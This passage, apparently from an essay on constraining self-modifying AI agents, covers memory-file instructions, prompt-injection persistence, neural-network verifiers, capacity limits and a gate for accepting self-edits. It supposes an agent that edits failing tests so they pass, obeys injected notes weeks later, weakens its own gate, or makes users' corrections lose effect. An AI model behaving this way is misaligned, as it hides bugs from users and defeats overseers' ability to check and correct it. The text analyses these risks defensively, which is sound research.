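An agent can change its behaviour without writing a simulator, because its model already acts as an interpreter for whatever is in the prompt. Suppose an agent that maintains software saves this note in its memory file: "If a test fails, change the test so that it passes." The harness adds the file to every later prompt. The agent's own code hasn't changed, but it now hides bugs it would previously have fixed.

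Von Neumann's 1945 design marked each word of memory as data or instruction, and the machine itself enforced the distinction. A harness can label saved text as "notes, not instructions", but the model reads the label as just more text and may still follow the notes as instructions. If an agent copies a prompt injection from a web page into its notes, it may therefore follow the injected instructions weeks later in an unrelated task.

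Developers can keep an agent's main instructions in a file that it can read but not write, and erase its notes after each task. A bad note then affects only one task, but the agent also loses everything useful it recorded.

Developers can also restrict the format. If an agent can only choose among four options for each of five settings, it has 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 possible configurations, and they could run a benchmark on all of them. A free-text note of 100 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10<sup>400</sup> possible versions, although most are nonsense. But the five settings couldn't express the notes that Xu's agent kept on which of its edits had worked.

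A third option is to let the agent change only some parts of the prompt, as Self-Harness does. Finally, a person can approve each change, which is more practical for prompts than for weights because people can read prompts. Storing a hash with each approval, as L3M does, would mean that any later change to the text needs a new approval. But the reviewer may not foresee how a change will affect the model. For example, "Keep reports short" looks harmless but could lead a model to leave out warnings.

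A type checker can't replace this reader. Consider two possible notes:

- "Ask the user before deleting a file."
- "Delete files without asking the user."

In TACIT, both notes have the type `String` and an empty capture set, so the compiler treats them alike. A compiler can work out the limits of a function because the language defines what each operation does and how operations combine. No such definition exists for what a sentence makes a model do, which depends on the weights, the rest of the prompt and often chance. Another language model could judge which note is more dangerous, but it would sometimes be wrong, so the gate wouldn't be sound.

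A type checker can still limit the code around the model, which is how ETAS can let an agent rewrite its prompt freely under a fixed contract. But the rewritten prompt may determine which permitted actions the model chooses, and when.

### What verifiers can prove about weights

A model's weights contain no sentences, named variables or loops, so a restricted programming language has no constructs to limit. A single round of training may also change every weight slightly. But the weights define an exact mathematical function, and researchers have built programs, called verifiers, that prove statements about such functions. The user gives the verifier a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it doesn't.

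Here is a tiny network with one input, *x*, and two neurons, *a* and *b*. Like many real neurons, each outputs 0 instead of a negative number.

```
a = 2x, or 0 if that is negative
b = x + 1, or 0 if that is negative
y = a - b
```

Suppose we want to prove that *y* is never below −1 when *x* is between 1 and 3. A simple verifier works out the range of each value in turn:

| Range of *x* | Range of *a* | Range of *b* | Range of *y* |
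|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 4 | −2 to 4 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 3 to 4 | 0 to 3 |

The first row is inconclusive because −2 is too low. It combines the smallest *a* with the largest *b*, although no single input produces both. When the verifier splits the inputs in half, it can prove the condition for each half. The eBPF verifier also tracks ranges and splits them. The best neural-network verifiers get tighter ranges by also tracking how values depend on one another, but they may still need an enormous number of splits.

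Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its tasks, which include the following:

| Network | Number of weights | Condition to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence get the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule for a range of flight situations |
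| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | As above |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the label |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It proved the condition for 1,982 of them and found a counterexample for the other 1,182. Most of the tasks involve small networks, with the sentence classifiers alone accounting for almost a third.

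Some networks much smaller than VGG16 are still difficult to verify. Researchers trained six image classifiers specifically to be robust, then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about them. It failed to settle 2,994 of the questions within 1,000 seconds each. For one classifier, it failed on 14% of the questions.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, none for Vibecheck, which came second, and 94 for the tool that came fourth. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs that a separate checker can confirm, as in proof-carrying code.

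Most of these conditions are also modest. For example, a proof that small changes to a picture don't alter its label doesn't show that the label is correct. The sentence classifiers are the closest to a language-model agent. One of them recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small classifier then labels. The verifier proves that the classifier gives the same label to every list within a box that contains known variants of the sentence. A new paraphrase could fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model.

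Language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, explain that transformers are especially hard to verify because of attention, a step that combines information from all the tokens. It takes a weighted average in which tokens with higher scores count more. The verifier often has only a range for each score and must find the lowest possible average. With 16 tokens, there are 65,536 ways to set every score to its minimum or maximum, but Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that the verifier needs to try only 17. The average is always lowest when the tokens with the smallest values get their maximum scores and the rest get their minimum, so the verifier only has to find the cut-off.

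For a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify from 20% to 78% at one size of pixel change. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. In synthetic tests, the new method certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, under 1% with 16, and none with 32 or more, while an agent's prompt can easily contain thousands of tokens.

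Verifying whole language models in this way is therefore far out of reach. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) avoids the problem of network size by treating text generation as a random process and checking the probabilities of its possible outcomes. It bounds the process to keep this manageable, but the number of outcomes still grows quickly. For example, five possible tokens at each of 20 steps allow about 95 trillion continuations.

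Retraining adds another difficulty, since a proof about the old weights doesn't cover the new ones. A developer could verify a small classifier, such as one that filters an agent's requests, again after every update. But no such proof exists for the agent's main model, which is too hard to analyse in this way even if its weights never change. This adds to the doubts about the transfer argument's third premise.

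### Limiting what an agent can become

Developers who can't prove what a model will do may still want to know whether it will keep learning reliably as it modifies itself. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows that this depends on the capacity of the family of predictors the agent can reach. A predictor is a rule that gives an answer for every input. A family's capacity, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the family contains a predictor for every possible combination of yes and no answers.

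Suppose the inputs are numbers, and each predictor answers "yes" if the number is at least some cut-off. For the single input 3, a cut-off of 2 gives "yes" and a cut-off of 4 gives "no". For the inputs 3 and 7, no cut-off gives "yes" to 3 and "no" to 7. The same problem arises for any two numbers, so the capacity is 1. Larger families have higher capacities:

| When the predictor answers "yes" | Capacity of the family |
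|---|---|
| The number is at least some cut-off | 1 |
| The number is in a particular interval | 2 |
| The number is in one of up to ten intervals | 20 |
| The number is in one of any number of intervals | Unlimited |

High capacity makes success on past examples less informative. If someone labels 20 numbers by tossing a coin, a predictor with ten intervals can always match all 20 labels, even though there is nothing to learn. Its perfect score is no evidence that it will label a twenty-first number correctly. An agent that can add an interval whenever it edits itself can keep matching its examples like this, however many examples it has.

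Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying agent keeps its guarantee of learning if and only if the family of all predictors it can reach has limited capacity. The guarantee is that a fixed number of examples, whatever the source of data, is enough for the agent to get close to the best predictor available to it. Limited capacity means that enough examples will accurately estimate the error rate of every reachable predictor at once. If the capacity is unlimited, then however many examples the agent gets, there is some source of data on which it may do badly.

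In an earlier version of the paper, the condition applied to each version of the agent separately. The revised theorem applies it to all the predictors together. The difference matters if the agent can switch freely among versions that each contain one fixed predictor. Each version has a capacity of 0, because it can't answer the same input both ways. But choosing among the versions is a form of learning, and the agent's capacity may be unlimited.

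Limiting the length of harness code is enough to limit capacity. There are fewer than 2<sup>8,001</sup> programs of up to 1,000 bytes, and a family needs at least 2<sup>*d*</sup> predictors to reach a capacity of *d*. The capacity is therefore at most 8,000 if the model and everything else are fixed and deterministic. Unlike the restrictions in eBPF or L3M, a length limit lets the agent use any language.

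### The two-part gate

Wang, Dorchen and Jin turn the theorem into a gate that accepts an edit only if it meets two conditions:

1. The new version belongs to a family whose capacity is below a limit that the developer has set in advance.
2. Its error rate on a set of validation examples is lower than the current version's by a required margin.

The margin has to allow for measurement error. Suppose there are enough examples to measure the error rate of every version in the family to within 2 percentage points, and the developer wants each edit to lower the true error rate by at least 1 point. The required margin is then 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points. If the current version has a measured error rate of 20%, the gate accepts a new version measured at 15% or below. The current version's true rate is at least 18% and the new one's is at most 17%, so the true improvement is at least 1 point.

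Lu's remedy for agents that learn from rejections was to draw new tests for every candidate. With the two-part gate, the developer can reuse the same examples, because the measurements are accurate for the whole family at once, no matter how the agent chooses its next proposal. This works only if the developer fixes the family and the margin before looking at the examples.

The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the capacity, which makes the guarantee impractical for many real agents. The ETAS patent agent ended with 18,449 characters of code. At eight bits per character, the length argument gives only an upper bound of about 148,000 on the capacity of programs that size, and the researchers had 50 questions. For neural networks, the earlier version of the paper suggests an upper bound that grows slightly faster than the number of weights, so a model with billions of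 weights would need billions of examples.

Such agents may still learn, because the theorem concerns a guarantee that has to hold for every possible source of data, and large neural networks often do well on new data without one. Wang, Dorchen and Jin anticipate this objection and reply that the risk builds up over hundreds of edits. Their evidence for this is limited. In a small experiment in the earlier version of the paper, a learner with the two-part gate accepted a few edits and then stopped, ending with a test loss (a measure of error) of 0.350, while a learner that kept adding capacity ended at 0.409. The revised version leaves out the experiments.

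The agent must also be unable to modify the gate, or at least unable to weaken the gate's limits. In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) suggest protecting the gate with hardware, a monitor that can't change, or approval by someone outside the system. They acknowledge that each option has shortcomings.

### Reliable learning and good aims

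Even a perfectly protected gate secures only generalisation, which means that an agent's measured performance carries over to new examples from the same source. It doesn't cover examples from a different source, which the agent may meet if its own actions change its surroundings. It also doesn't make the agent's aims good. Suppose a shop scores its agent on how well it predicts which customers will believe a false claim about a product. A single cut-off on customer age might predict this quite well. The family of such cut-offs has a capacity of 1, so the agent could learn one from few examples and pass the gate easily.

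The later paper argues that a safe agent must also remain "teachable", meaning that people can still correct it after it has modified itself. An agent might change its training so that users' corrections have less and less effect while its task scores keep improving. Ordinary tests of its current behaviour could miss this. Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose giving each new version a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much it improves on related cases that the corrections didn't include. The gate would reject a version that had become too hard to correct.

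They tried this on a small classifier, comparing a version that stopped training at a set limit with one that trained well past it. Both were about 92% accurate on ordinary examples. After the same corrections, accuracy on related cases rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is much smaller than the variation between runs, and neither classifier was modifying itself.
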